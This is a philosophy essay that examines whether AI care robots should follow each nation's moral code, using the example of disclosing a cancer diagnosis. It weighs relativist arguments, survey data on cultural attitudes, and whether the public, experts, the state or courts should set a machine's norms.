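The Andersons objected to relativism mainly because it rules out criticism of anything the majority in a society approves, however heinous. The consequence is worse for machines, because the argument for national tuning also requires them to act on local norms. Suppose a hospital in a slave-holding society buys care robots, and the local code requires staff to report any slave who talks of escaping. Reporting is then right in that society (premise 2), so the robot ought to report (premise 3), and an engineer who quietly left this function out would have built a defective robot.

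A committed relativist can accept the conclusion and object that the critic has assumed what needs proving, since only someone who already rejects relativism thinks slavery is wrong regardless of any moral code. This objection is partly fair, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a more careful criticism, that people have more reason to trust their conviction about such practices than to trust any argument for relativism. Someone who is surer that slavery is wrong everywhere than that moral truth depends on codes can reasonably give up relativism.

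Other relativists would deny that they have to approve of the robot. An appraiser relativist judges by her own society's standards, so an engineer from country A can condemn the robot by A's code and refuse to work on it. Harman can also reply that his relativism does not cover judgments that a person is evil or an institution unjust, so he can call slavery unjust without relativising the judgment to the slave-holders' agreement. He thought it odd to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews, but only because this sounds too weak for a man whom moral considerations could not reach. He also left open whether some moralities are objectively better than others.

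Wong could go further and deny that the slave-holders' morality is true. His limits may not be enough for this, since slave-holders may return good for good among themselves. He needs to count the slaves among the people whose cooperation and flourishing matter. The philosopher David Copp has a related theory that seems to exclude slavery more directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copp thinks a society's moral code is justified only if the society would be irrational not to choose it, given its needs and values. He expects any justified code to promote people's basic needs, including self-respect, which is hard to reconcile with allowing people to be owned.

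All of these replies allow a relativist to condemn the robot, but only by giving up the claim that a society's approval is enough to make an act right in that society. So the objection defeats premise 2 but not more moderate forms of relativism. On Wong's view, for example, a designer may follow a local code only if it meets conditions that the society did not set for itself. Under those conditions, the robot that deflects the patient's question in B might well be acceptable, and the robot that reports slaves probably would not be. Many people who favour national tuning would presumably be happy with that result.

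### The nurse who disagrees with her country

A nurse in country B believes that a patient who asks about her diagnosis should get an honest answer, and she wants the hospital to change the robot. Most people in B disagree with her. If B's moral code is whatever most people there accept, she is wrong by definition, whatever her arguments, until she persuades a majority. Her opponents then become wrong, although nothing about illness, families or honesty has changed.

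An early proposal in machine ethics came close to building this in. In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki suggested that household robots might be safer if they searched the web for people's opinions and usual behaviour and imitated "millions, not a few", instead of following rules that ethicists had chosen. On the nurse's ward, such a robot would always side with the majority against her. The Andersons suspected that users would want machines to behave better than the average person.

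Benedict knew that societies can be hard on people who do not fit. She described a man on the Melanesian island of Dobu whose neighbours thought him crazy because he was kind and liked to be helpful. Her theory explains why he seemed abnormal to them, but if morality is just approved habit, he could not have been right to think his neighbours should be kinder.

A relativist can do better by separating a society's code from its members' current opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moral truth in a society might depend on what its fundamental standards imply, and people can be mistaken about that. The nurse could argue that B's practice is meant to spare patients suffering, but that patients who suspect the truth and have nobody to discuss it with suffer more. Similarly, opponents of slavery in the United States made some headway before the Civil War by drawing out the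 implications of values that other Americans already held.

This reply allows many reformers to be right, but it makes national tuning harder. The best evidence of national differences comes from surveys and online games, which record opinions. If B's code is whatever its fundamental standards imply, a designer has to interpret those standards, and the nurse's interpretation may be better than the majority's. The robot would also need a way to change its behaviour when someone found a better interpretation. Marcello Guarini, who trained neural networks to classify moral cases, argued that anyone who builds a machine that cannot question what it was first taught is assuming a kind of perfection in the designer. A nation that fixed its majority's opinions in a robot would be making the same assumption about the majority.

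The reply does not help a reformer who rejects the fundamental standards. Suppose the nurse thinks that a patient's claim to the truth matters more than her comfort, and B's standards do put comfort first. The relativist has to explain why those standards have authority over the nurse. One explanation is that reasonable and well-informed members of B would accept them, but then it is unclear why acceptance by reasonable people elsewhere shouldn't count too. Another is that members of B have implicitly agreed to them, as Harman's theory holds. But agreements reflect the bargaining power of the people who make them, and patients and junior nurses may have had very little.

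The objection succeeds in the nurse's case because a relativist who relies on premise 2 can give her no reason except that she is in B. A relativist could reply that every moral theory implies that somebody is wrong, but a universalist who thought the nurse mistaken would owe her a reason about patients.

### Whether relativism supports tolerance

Relativism appeals to people partly because it seems to discourage one nation from imposing its morality on another. A firm might adopt it to avoid what Cave and colleagues call value imperialism. Williams attacked this reasoning in *Interlude* as vulgar relativism. The vulgar relativist holds that "right" can only mean right for a given society, and that what is right for a society is what helps keep it going. She concludes that people in one society are wrong to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

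Williams saw that the relativist's conclusion relies on a sense of right and wrong that is not relative to any society, although the starting point allowed no such sense. His example in *Interlude* is human sacrifice among the Ashanti of West Africa. The relativist starts from the claim that sacrifice was "right for" the Ashanti, slides to the claim that it was right among the Ashanti, and then to the claim that sacrifice among the Ashanti was right and outsiders had no business interfering. That last claim is an ordinary moral judgment about what outsiders may do. The Andersons similarly wrote that a relativist cannot call anything absolutely good, even tolerance.

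Some societies' codes are intolerant, so relativists can't defend tolerance by saying that it is good relative to each society's code. Suppose most people in country A think that hiding a diagnosis is so wrong that A should stamp it out abroad. By A's code, its firms ought to sell country B robots that tell every patient the truth, and perhaps make that setting difficult to change. A's engineers could do this and still be consistent relativists.

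The anthropologists who issued the 1947 statement on human rights, soon after the defeat of Nazi Germany, did not want respect for cultures to shelter conquest and discrimination. They hoped that an appeal to a people's underlying values might restrain a government like the Nazi one. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), this raises the question of why outsiders may use their own values in deciding to call on Germans to reject Nazism, but not in deciding to do something more direct.

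Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) suggests that relativists who think their view implies tolerance have drifted into nihilism, the view that no moral code is true. If no code were true, country A would have no moral truth to impose on country B, but B's hospitals would also have no moral grounds to object if A's firms imposed their robots anyway.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wong tried to repair the argument by adding the ethical principle that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them, assuming the others are rational and well informed. If the moralities of A and B are both true, a firm in A may be unable to give people in B any reason to accept robots that override families, because all its reasons depend on ranking autonomy first. The principle would therefore forbid interference in more cases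 if relativism were true. But Wong took the principle from Kant, who was not a relativist, and it is unclear whether relativists have their own reason to accept it.

In later work Wong argued that any adequate morality must include what he calls accommodation, a commitment to peaceful and non-coercive relations with people one disagrees with. He reasoned that serious moral disagreement is inevitable and people need to cooperate despite it. This is a good argument for consulting B's hospitals before selling them a robot, but it comes from the universal part of his theory, the limits that apply to every morality.

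Some studies find that people who accept relativism tend to be more tolerant. If so, a firm staffed by relativists might be considerate toward the countries it exports to, even though their reasoning is mistaken.

Williams himself kept a limited relativism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his relativism of distance. He thought it inappropriate to call a way of life just or unjust when it is not a real option for the people judging it. Nobody today could take up the outlook of a medieval samurai, for example. But a firm in A and a hospital in B that are negotiating over a robot's settings could each adopt the other's policy, so on Williams's view they can properly judge each other's.

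The objection about tolerance therefore holds. Relativism cannot explain why a foreign firm should defer to its customers' moral code, so the argument for national machines needs another premise. Wong's principle about justifying interference might provide one, but a universalist can accept that principle too.

### What disagreement shows

Most arguments for relativism start from moral disagreement. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) reconstructs the reasoning: I should not fault people for reaching different moral verdicts, because I would probably have reached theirs if I had grown up in their culture. An engineer in country A can easily think this about country B. But if she had grown up in B, she would probably also share its beliefs about the causes of cancer, and nobody concludes from this that the causes of cancer vary by country.

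Relativists reply that some moral disagreements, unlike disagreements about disease, would survive any amount of evidence and clear thinking. Harman turns this into an argument with two assumptions. The first is that a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance of the facts, a failure to think something through, or a defect such as confusion or mental illness. The second is that some people with none of these failings reject a demand that applies to others. Examples are the Hopi, whose attitude to animals Brandt described, and professional criminals in the United States who have no qualms about killing for gain. If both assumptions are true, people can be subject to different moral demands with no deeper moral demand behind them.

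Harman admitted that he could not prove his assumption about when a demand applies, and many philosophers reject it. They think a moral demand can apply to someone who has no inclination to follow it, in which case the professional killer is doing wrong. His other assumption, that some people reject a demand without any failing, is as hard to test as Brandt's claim about the Hopi. Universalists have a similar problem. They often attribute disagreement to prejudice or self-interest, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it is difficult to establish empirically that self-interest is the source. *A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* concedes that disagreement is probably the best support Harman could have chosen, but argues that his defence still fails.

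Philosophers also disagree about relativism itself and seem no closer to settling the dispute. If lasting disagreement shows that there is no objective truth about what to tell patients, it should also show that there is no objective truth about relativism. A relativist can accept this and say that relativism is true only within some frameworks, but then a designer who doesn't share those frameworks has no reason to build on it. Or the relativist can argue that reason can settle the dispute about relativism but not the one about patients, which may be true but would need an argument.

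According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Velleman's relativism does not depend on disagreement, because he thinks communities divide conduct into different types of action. There may then be no single act that one community condemns and the other approves. Perhaps doctors in A inform patients, while people in B have no category of informing and see only something like taking away a sick woman's hope. This would be harder for a designer to handle than a difference in ranking, since a program like the Andersons' can score only the options it can describe. But it is doubtful that A and B differ this much, because the patient's relatives asked the staff not to tell her, so they evidently have the idea of telling her.

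The objection from disagreement therefore defeats anyone who infers relativism directly from surveys, but it does not show that relativism is false. Well-informed people may still disagree about how to rank the family's authority and the patient's wish to know, however long they talk. Wong uses the term "moral ambivalence" for a common reaction in which a person disagrees with someone's moral judgment but recognises that it is reasonable, and becomes less confident that her own is uniquely right. An ambivalent engineer in A might agree to build the robot that B wants because she doubts her own view, even if she does not believe that B's code makes it right to deflect the question.

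### Whether the Andersons refute relativism

The Andersons thought that relativists drew the wrong conclusion from two truths. The first is that societies have their own customs. The Andersons held that designers can respect customs that raise no ethical issue, but that this is no reason to tolerate unethical practices. The second is that even experts cannot yet agree about some difficult issues, such as abortion, but it does not follow that every view about abortion is equally correct. According to the Andersons, most ethicists believe that people should keep looking for a single correct position, either by deriving it from principles that all ethicists accept or by showing that it fits better with their other beliefs.

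The Andersons concluded from this that consistency matters more than completeness in a machine's ethical theory. The theory will be incomplete, because nobody can yet give a machine principles that resolve every ethical dispute. They even hoped that trying to implement ethical theories in machines would help ethicists by exposing inconsistencies in those theories.

The Andersons are right that neither truth entails relativism, but Harman and Wong could agree. The harder case for the Andersons is two societies that share values and know the same facts but rank those values differently. This is more than a difference of custom, and calling it an unresolved issue assumes that a resolution exists, which a relativist doubts.

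The Andersons' positive case rests mainly on moral conviction. Experts in ethics and most other people believe that slavery and torturing a baby are wrong even where a society approves of them. This is a good reason to reject premise 2, since those beliefs are far more secure than any theory about moral codes. It will not persuade a relativist who accepts that such acts are right where a society approves of them, because her view conflicts only with her critics' code. The Andersons also appeal to most ethicists' view of relativism itself, but this carries less weight because a relativist may regard ethicists as one more group with its own code.

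The Andersons refute the quick inference from moral diversity to relativism, but they only decline to accept the more careful versions. Their program didn't need a refutation of those, because its calculation is the same whether agreement among medical ethicists is evidence of a moral truth or merely the code of a profession. The difference would matter if a hospital in country B complained that the program's principle gave patients too much say. The Andersons would ask whether the hospital had found a mistake in the principle, while a designer who accepted premise 2 would ask only whether the complaint reflected B's code.

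### Two codes at one bedside

Some cases involve more than one society. Suppose a firm in country C built the care robot, a hospital in country B uses it, and the patient who asks "Do I have cancer?" is visiting from country A.

An agent relativist has to decide who is acting. If the robot acts on behalf of its programmers, C's standards apply. If it is an instrument of the hospital, as an infusion pump is, then the hospital is the agent and B's standards apply. For an appraiser relativist, the relevant code depends on who is judging. The engineer judges by C's code, the nurse by B's, and the patient by A's. Each verdict can be true relative to the person who gives it, but the robot can give only one answer.

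Harman combines the two approaches. He thinks that when a relativist says without qualification that someone ought to do something, she presupposes that she, her audience and the person she is judging all accept the same morality. On this ward there may be no such morality, in which case nobody can properly tell the engineers what they ought to have done. A single person may also accept two moralities that conflict. Harman's example is Antigone, who in Greek tragedy had to choose between her king's orders and her duty to bury her brother. He allows that opposite judgments about her can both be true, which may be sensible but does not give a robot a usable instruction.

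The relativist could add a rule for choosing which society's norms apply, and premise 2 already contains one, since it ties rightness to the place where the act happens. But societies can disagree about whether place should determine which norms apply. Suppose A's code holds that hospitals should follow the norms of the patient's home country, and B's code holds that they should follow those of the country where the hospital is. When a patient from A is in a hospital in B, A's norms apply under A's code and B's norms apply under B's code. When a patient from B is in a hospital in A, each society's code requires the hospital to follow the other society's norms.

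The same problem arises in law when two countries' laws each refer a case to the other, and courts have rules for ending the loop. A designer could write a similar rule for robots. But if A and B disagree about the rule, its justification has to come from outside their two codes.

Pomona College's notes on Williams describe a problem for the view that right conduct is whatever keeps a society going. When two groups disagree about whether they belong to the same society, nobody can work out which rules would maintain it until someone settles what the society is, and that may be what the groups are fighting about. The notes give the example of postcolonial states, whose borders rarely matched existing cultural or political groups.

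Lu finds the same gap in relativism when discussing future AI systems whose moral capacities exceed any human's. If such a system reached moral verdicts that people found alien, a relativist could describe it as having its own moral culture, but would have no criterion for deciding between its verdicts and theirs, and so no advice about what to do. Lu also worries that an overly relativist basis could make AI systems behave unpredictably or arbitrarily. For a care robot, that worry seems justified only when it has to deal with more than one moral code. A robot that always follows society B's code could be as predictable as one with universal rules.

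Lu does not think universalism does much better. A rigidly universalist system might overlook local differences that matter. And if objective moral facts exist, a superhuman AI is more likely than people to discover them, which is little help to people who won't trust it. A relativist can fairly make a similar reply about the patient from A. Universalists disagree about what the robot should tell her, and they can't find the correct answer just by believing that there is one.

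Even so, the universalist is better placed to design this robot. She can weigh the patient's question, the family's request and the ward's expectations together, and argue with colleagues from A, B and C about how much each should count. A relativist who relies on premise 2 cannot begin until someone tells her which society's code to use.

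## Whose norms count as a nation's

Under premise 4, the relativist designer should use the nation's code. This helps only if the nation has a code on the matter and somebody can say what it is. People in one country, or even one city, can disagree about the patient's question to the care robot as sharply as A and B do.

### Four groups in Los Angeles

For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers described a patient whose cancer had spread and could not be cured. They asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, whether the doctor should say the patient would probably die, and who should decide whether to use machines to prolong the patient's life for a little while.

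| Share who agreed | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient about the cancer | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| Tell the patient that death is likely | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| Let the patient decide about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

In every group, at least 90% thought the doctor should tell the family. They disagreed about whether the patient should hear as well.

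A robot tuned to a single American code would presumably tell the patient about the cancer, against the view of about half the older Korean Americans. Giving each ethnic group its own code would still go against some members' views, because the groups were divided too. Among Korean Americans over 80, only 25% wanted the doctor to disclose the cancer, compared with 52% of the younger ones. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with "Anglos" favoured disclosure, compared with 60% of the others. Among European Americans, 52% of Jewish respondents would tell a patient that death was likely, compared with 75% of the rest.

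Blackhall and colleagues said they did not want to convince ethicists that Korean Americans and European Americans need separate moral rules. They advised doctors to ask each patient whether she wants the information or would rather leave it to her family. Their respondents were elderly volunteers who answered more than thirty years ago, so the percentages may be quite different now, though the disagreement has probably not disappeared.

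A relativist could also recognize separate moral codes for groups smaller than an ethnic group. In *Answering Moral Skepticism*, Kagan describes relativism as allowing morality to vary between groups within a single society, so there could be one code for Korean Americans, another for Korean American Buddhists, and another for a particular family.

### How much of the variation is national

Surveys of values in general suggest that nationality is a weak guide to what a person cares about. In *Whence differences in value priorities*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used three data sets: students and teachers in 67 countries, and representative samples from 19 European countries and from 62 countries in the World Values Survey. The smallest had nearly 42,000 people. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that strong claims about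 culture determining values are false.

*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that a person's country explains on average only 2% to 12% of the variation in individuals' values. In two equally large countries where ratings of a value follow bell curves of the same shape, but one country's average is a little higher, 12% would mean that a random person from the higher country rates the value above a random person from the other about 70% of the time. At 2%, this would happen about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the averages were equal.

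These figures are averages, so some pairs of countries must be further apart. Fischer and Schwartz also found that conformity values, unlike the others, seemed to be shared by members of a culture. In Schwartz's scheme, conformity includes obedience and honouring one's parents and elders, which is fairly close to the question of a family's authority over a patient.

People who share an abstract value may associate it with different conduct. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The typical examples differed between countries, but they also varied a great deal within each country. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier evidence that Turks value equality as much as other Europeans do but endorse equality between men and women less strongly. So a designer who learns that people in a nation value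 honesty still has to find out what they consider an honest answer to a patient.

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) object to this emphasis on individuals. In *On "Nationology"*, they argue that culture is collective by definition. Averaging answers within a town cancels out individual quirks, and once they had averaged World Values Survey answers by town or region, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation. *A New Way to Look at the Data* offers them some support. It compared groups divided by sex, age, education, income, religion or country, and found that countries overlapped less than the other kinds of group, and that the overlap was smallest for moral attitudes to personal and sexual matters. Even so, on average 93% of the groups' responses overlapped.

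Both sides can be right about the same data. Averages show that nations have tendencies, and they give premise 4 some support against rival groupings, since replacing national codes with regional ones might gain a designer little. But a robot has to answer one patient at a time, and her town's average is a poor guide to her values. A designer also cannot count on nations becoming more uniform, because *Worldwide divergence of values* reports that disagreement seems to be rising within some countries and falling within others.

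### Culture as a list of rules

A defender of premise 4 could reply that a code is more than a tally of opinions, and may be a set of rules that even dissenters know, much as people know the grammar of their language while breaking it. Moody-Adams rejects the conception of culture behind this reply in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places*. She argues that cultures grow by mixing with and borrowing from one another, and that they are full of contradictions and possibilities for change. If she is right, anyone who writes down a culture's rules has to choose between members who would state them differently.

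CancerNetwork, a website for oncologists, presents a case in which doctors faced this choice. A 37-year-old ultra-orthodox Jewish mother of two had pancreatic cancer that had spread to her liver. Her family asked the doctors not to tell her how serious it was, saying that in their culture such information goes to the husband, who would decide with his rabbi what she should know. When her family was out of the room, she repeatedly told a junior doctor that she wanted to know. She belonged to the culture as much as her husband did, so a doctor who took the family's account as the culture's rule would be siding with some of its members against another.

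Anthropologists have begun to make a similar complaint about AI. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, objects to the assumption that engineers can infer values from behaviour, measure them and make them targets for a machine. She relies on a distinction between thin and thick description, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink covers only the quick contraction of an eyelid, so it also fits a twitch. A thick description includes what the wink meant to the people involved. Geertz applied the idea to cockfights in Bali, where a man might bet a large part of his year's income at even odds on a clearly outmatched bird. This looks irrational until an observer learns that the bets are about alliances and saving face.

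Silence about a diagnosis may need a thick description too. Blackhall and colleagues wondered whether patients usually know their diagnosis without being told, and whether relatives communicate it without words. In some families, "don't tell her" may mean that nobody should say it aloud. If a designer records only the rule against telling, the robot might assure the patient that nothing is wrong, which would contradict what she and her family already understand.

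Schmer-Galunder wants communities affected by AI to have more authority over how others interpret their values. She admits that her own discipline once classified peoples for colonial administrators, and thinks AI developers risk repeating its mistakes. She also concedes that one to three years of fieldwork is impractical for building software. Her criticism is persuasive against any moral code that a foreign firm compiles from questionnaires. But it leaves open who should speak for a community when its members disagree, and the hospital still has to decide how its robot will behave.

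### When 55% of a country want patients told

Suppose 55% of people in country D think doctors should tell patients that they have cancer, and 45% think doctors should not. Assume for now that everyone wants the same for herself as for others, and that a representative sample of 1,000 people in D develop cancer.

Under a majority rule, D's care robots support disclosure for everyone, and 450 patients are treated against their own view. A regional rule may do better. Suppose D has two equally sized regions, and 75% of people in the north favour disclosure but only 35% in the south. Robots in the north then act against the views of 125 of their 500 patients, and robots in the south, which keep the diagnosis from everyone, act against the views of 175, for a total of 300. The regional rule does better only because the regions differ. If both were split 55 to 45, the two rules would give the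 same result.

The hospital could instead ask each patient what she wants and have the robot follow her answer. If the hospital records every answer correctly, the robot goes against nobody's wishes, but an error rate of one in 20 would affect 50 of every 1,000 patients. A nurse can ask at admission, before any test, so that the question doesn't hint at a result, and preferably when the relatives aren't present.

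The same calculation applies to the Los Angeles survey if each respondent's answer about a patient also reflects what she would want for herself.

| People treated against their own view | Country D (of 1,000) | Los Angeles survey (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all, set by the majority | 450 | 226 |
| A rule for each region or ethnic group | 300 | 214 |
| Each patient's own wish, correctly recorded | 0 | 0 |

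In Los Angeles, giving each of the four ethnic groups its own rule would leave only 12 fewer people out of 800 with a rule they disagreed with. Most Mexican Americans favoured disclosure, so their rule would match the general one, and 70 of them would still disagree with it. The rule for Korean Americans would change, but they were so evenly divided that 94 would disagree with the new rule, compared with 106 for the old one. Although ethnicity was the best predictor of people's answers in the survey, it would be a poor basis for a robot's rules.

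This count makes asking each patient look better than it is, because it covers only what patients want for themselves. Some of the 45% in D may expect relatives to decide even when the patient asks, and they will object to a robot that follows the patient's wish. If relatives' views were unrelated to patients', about 248 of the 1,000 patients would want to know and have a closest relative who was opposed. Families probably tend to agree, so the real number would be lower.

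Asking the patient is therefore not neutral between the codes of A and B, because it ranks her authority above her family's, however she uses it. Blackhall and colleagues accept this, and describe it as a broader view of autonomy that respects patients' cultural values. A patient who prefers the family-centred practice can have it by saying "talk to my son". Someone's wishes must be overridden only when she wants to know and her relatives don't want her told, and overriding the person who is ill seems worse. A strict defender of B's code will disagree, but cannot object that asking ignores what people in the nation want, because a national rule ignores more of them.

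It is not always possible to ask people what they want. A car cannot ask a pedestrian before it brakes, and a hospital needs a default for patients who were never asked. In such cases someone has to decide on the nation's behalf, and the obvious candidates are the public, experts, the government and the courts.

### Public opinion

Rzepka and Araki's household robot searches the web and relies on the public's moral views. This prevents a few designers from imposing their own ethics, and one person's mistake has little effect among millions of opinions.

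The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet gave a more exact defence of majorities. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of judging a question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But his theorem assumes that the correct answer doesn't depend on what the majority thinks, so a relativist who holds premise 2 cannot use it. Members of one society also don't judge independently, since they learn their morals from one another. The web is also an odd source for a nation's norms, since people in about 20 countries write in Spanish, for example, and patients in their eighties probably post less than their grandchildren do.

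The Andersons had wanted machines to behave better than the average person, but they later gave majority opinion a role in one field. In 2020 they published a framework with Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine experiment, and Beishui Liao. The framework would present members of the public with short cases in which values conflict, collect their choices, and use machine learning to extract principles that could guide policy and autonomous systems.

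Susan Leigh Anderson explained her change of mind in an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). She thinks driverless cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do, but that the public resists them, largely because one killed someone in Arizona. She thinks the public might accept the cars, and fewer people would die, if people could say what the cars should do when a death is unavoidable and the cars followed the majority view, "probably for a particular society". She still holds that, in general, applied ethicists should work out the principles for machines. She also expects people to challenge the majority's policies and hopes better ones will replace them, as happens with laws.

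This is a good argument for consulting the public, but it does not depend on relativism. The majority's view matters because following it would get a safer technology onto the roads. Following the majority has no obvious similar benefit for the care robot. If patients dislike how it handles questions about cancer, the hospital can leave those questions to a nurse, and nobody dies because of the delay. Majorities can also place a burden on other people. A car that followed the Moral Machine's players in favouring the young would disadvantage pensioners however strongly they objected.

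### Expert commissions

Germany's transport ministry turned to an expert commission for ethical rules on automated driving. The commission, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, included lawyers, philosophers and engineers, and it published 20 rules in 2017. The rules forbid a car in an unavoidable accident from considering personal features such as age, sex, and physical or mental condition. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, though they allow that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. In 2021 the German parliament added the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics to its road traffic law for driverless vehicles.

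A commission can hear evidence, work through difficult cases and publish its reasons, which an online poll cannot do. It can also protect people whom a majority would sacrifice. If 55% of Germans wanted cars to hit a pensioner rather than a child, the German commission's rule would still forbid it. The commission based its rules on human dignity, which it did not regard as a specifically German value. So a relativist who treats those rules as Germany's code has to ignore the reasons the commission gave for them.

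Letting experts set the rules is risky because they don't answer to the people who have to live with them, and they may mistake a professional habit for a moral truth. Blackhall and colleagues cite two surveys of American doctors. In 1961, 90% did not tell patients that they had cancer, but by 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them. A commission of leading doctors would probably have wanted the robot to deflect the patient's question in 1961 and to answer it honestly in 1979, and it might have been equally confident both times.

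### The state

An elected government has a better claim than a panel of experts to speak for the nation, and any government can enforce what it decides. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China to uphold core socialist values. They also prohibit content such as incitement to subvert state power, ethnic discrimination and pornography. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee turned the requirements into tests in a technical document. For instance, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

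The core socialist values are an official list of twelve, so a Chinese designer does not have to guess which values the state endorses. The list is less useful when a patient's family asks that she not be told her diagnosis, because it includes both honesty and harmony without ranking them. Honesty suggests telling her, while harmony might suggest respecting the family's request. It is also a problem to treat the list as the nation's moral code, because people in China cannot freely campaign against it, and its official status is therefore weak evidence that most of them accept it.

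The United States government sets norms for the language models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told federal agencies to buy only models that are ideologically neutral and truthful when users ask for factual information. The order contrasts neutrality with "dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on applying these requirements to contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order does not regulate what companies sell to private customers.

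Taken literally, the order could affect a care robot in a federal veterans' hospital, because a patient who asks "Do I have cancer?" is requesting a fact. The robot would seem to break the first principle if it denied the diagnosis, but probably not if it fetched a doctor.

The government, like any customer, may decide what it wants to buy. Neutrality is an attractive aim in a divided country, but it requires people to agree on what is neutral. Many Americans regard diversity, equity and inclusion as ordinary fairness, and would say that the order is not neutral. Six months earlier, Trump had revoked his predecessor's main order on AI, which had directed agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms. Americans' moral norms are unlikely to have changed that January, but if the state speaks for the nation, a machine tuned to the nation's norms has to change whenever the government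 does.

### Courts and existing law

A designer can also look up the law. It changes more slowly than opinion, and it can bind governments and majorities as well as companies. Judges hear both sides and give reasons. They often have to work out what a society's existing standards imply for a case nobody foresaw, which is what the more careful relativist thinks a moral code requires. The nurse in country B who disagrees with her neighbours could win in court without first persuading most of them.

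In American law, the doctrine of informed consent entitles patients to the information they need to decide about treatment, and Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act to protect their control over their care. Blackhall and colleagues think a doctor can respect this doctrine and still let a patient leave everything to her family, as long as that is her own choice.

Law is biased toward some cultures' norms. Blackhall and colleagues note the complaint that the preoccupation with individual rights in Western medicine and bioethics reflects one culture's outlook. Most of the older Korean Americans in their survey wanted the family to decide about life support, although American law starts from the patient's right to decide. Law is also an incomplete guide to morality because it permits many wrongs. For example, a robot could dismiss a frightened patient's questions for days without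 breaking any law.

Courts can act only when somebody brings a case. In 1995 Japan's Supreme Court ruled for a hospital whose doctor had suspected gallbladder cancer but told the patient she had gallstones. She put off the operation the doctor recommended and later died, and her family sued. A patient who never finds out that a robot misled her has no reason to go to court.

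## Reasons for national tuning that do not depend on relativism

A court or parliament can set rules for a nation's machines without anyone thinking that its decision makes the rules right. Similarly, a universalist may believe that care robots everywhere ought to answer the patient's question honestly, and still believe that country B is entitled to have its robots deflect it. This universalist accepts the conclusion of the argument for national machines but rejects the premise that whatever conforms to a society's code is right in that society.

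Someone who rejects relativism could still support national tuning. She might believe that a people has a right to govern itself, that imposing values on others is wrong, that machines need to fit their surroundings for practical reasons, or that it is uncertain which moral code is correct. Many governments are already paying for AI of their own, but much of that spending is for other reasons.

### Sovereign AI

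Officials and companies usually call such projects "sovereign AI". Gordon (2026) reports in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that Europeans mainly want to keep personal data at home, while the Middle East and much of Asia hope that a local AI industry will pay off. Smaller economies worry that a foreign supplier could cut off their access.

All of these motives would remain even if every nation had the same moral code. Country B might build its own data centres so that nobody abroad can switch off its hospital robots, but run the robots on exactly the rules that A uses. Or it could rent robots from A and tune them to its own norms, which would leave its supply as insecure as before.

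*Sovereign AI* (2025) treats norms as only one of four pillars of sovereignty, alongside data, computing power and models. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes control over data and infrastructure from economic security and growth. It also describes a defensive aim, which is to keep foreign powers from dominating a nation's language and cultural production. That aim is closer to a moral one, but a country can protect its language without having its own moral view on, for example, lying to the sick.

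Actual projects often mix these aims. *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?* (Levy Daniel, 2026) discusses Latam-GPT, a language model that Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence launched in February 2026 with the backing of 65 institutions from 15 countries. Its developers want greater technological autonomy for the region and a model that understands the region's dialects, history and culture. But they built it on Meta's LLaMA model and use Amazon's cloud, and the chatbot that collects training data for it runs on OpenAI's software. Relying on these companies is a serious weakness if the goal is independence from foreign suppliers, but it matters less if the goal is a model that understands Chilean Spanish.

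Some governments do give moral reasons. Nicholas Morieson, writing in E-International Relations (2025), argues that China and India want to stop Washington from dictating the values in their AI, and that calling their policies mere protectionism overlooks this. He also reports that China's plans strengthen party control and that India's align AI with a Hindu civilizational identity, so these values may be the ruling party's more than the nation's.

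### Self-government

The argument from self-government runs as follows.

1. A people has a right to decide the rules that others must follow when they exercise power over its members.
2. Whoever deploys a care robot exercises power over its patients.
3. The right to decide does not depend on deciding correctly.

Therefore, a people may require the machines that act on its members to follow rules it has chosen, even if those rules are mistaken.

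In *Philosophy and Democracy*, the political theorist Michael Walzer (1981) argues that when a people makes its laws, it has "a right to act wrongly" within some area. He accepts for the sake of argument that political questions can have objectively right answers. But in his view, people are entitled to make the laws because they have to live under them, not because they know best.

Walzer imagines two buttons on his desk that would put two rival policies into effect. He is sure which policy is right, but he thinks that as a citizen of a democracy he has to wait for the people to decide and press the button they choose. An engineer in country A who maintains B's care robots has much the same power, since she could switch them from deflecting to disclosing with a software update. By Walzer's reasoning, being right about what to tell patients would not entitle her to do it, and she has less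 standing than he does because she isn't a citizen of B.

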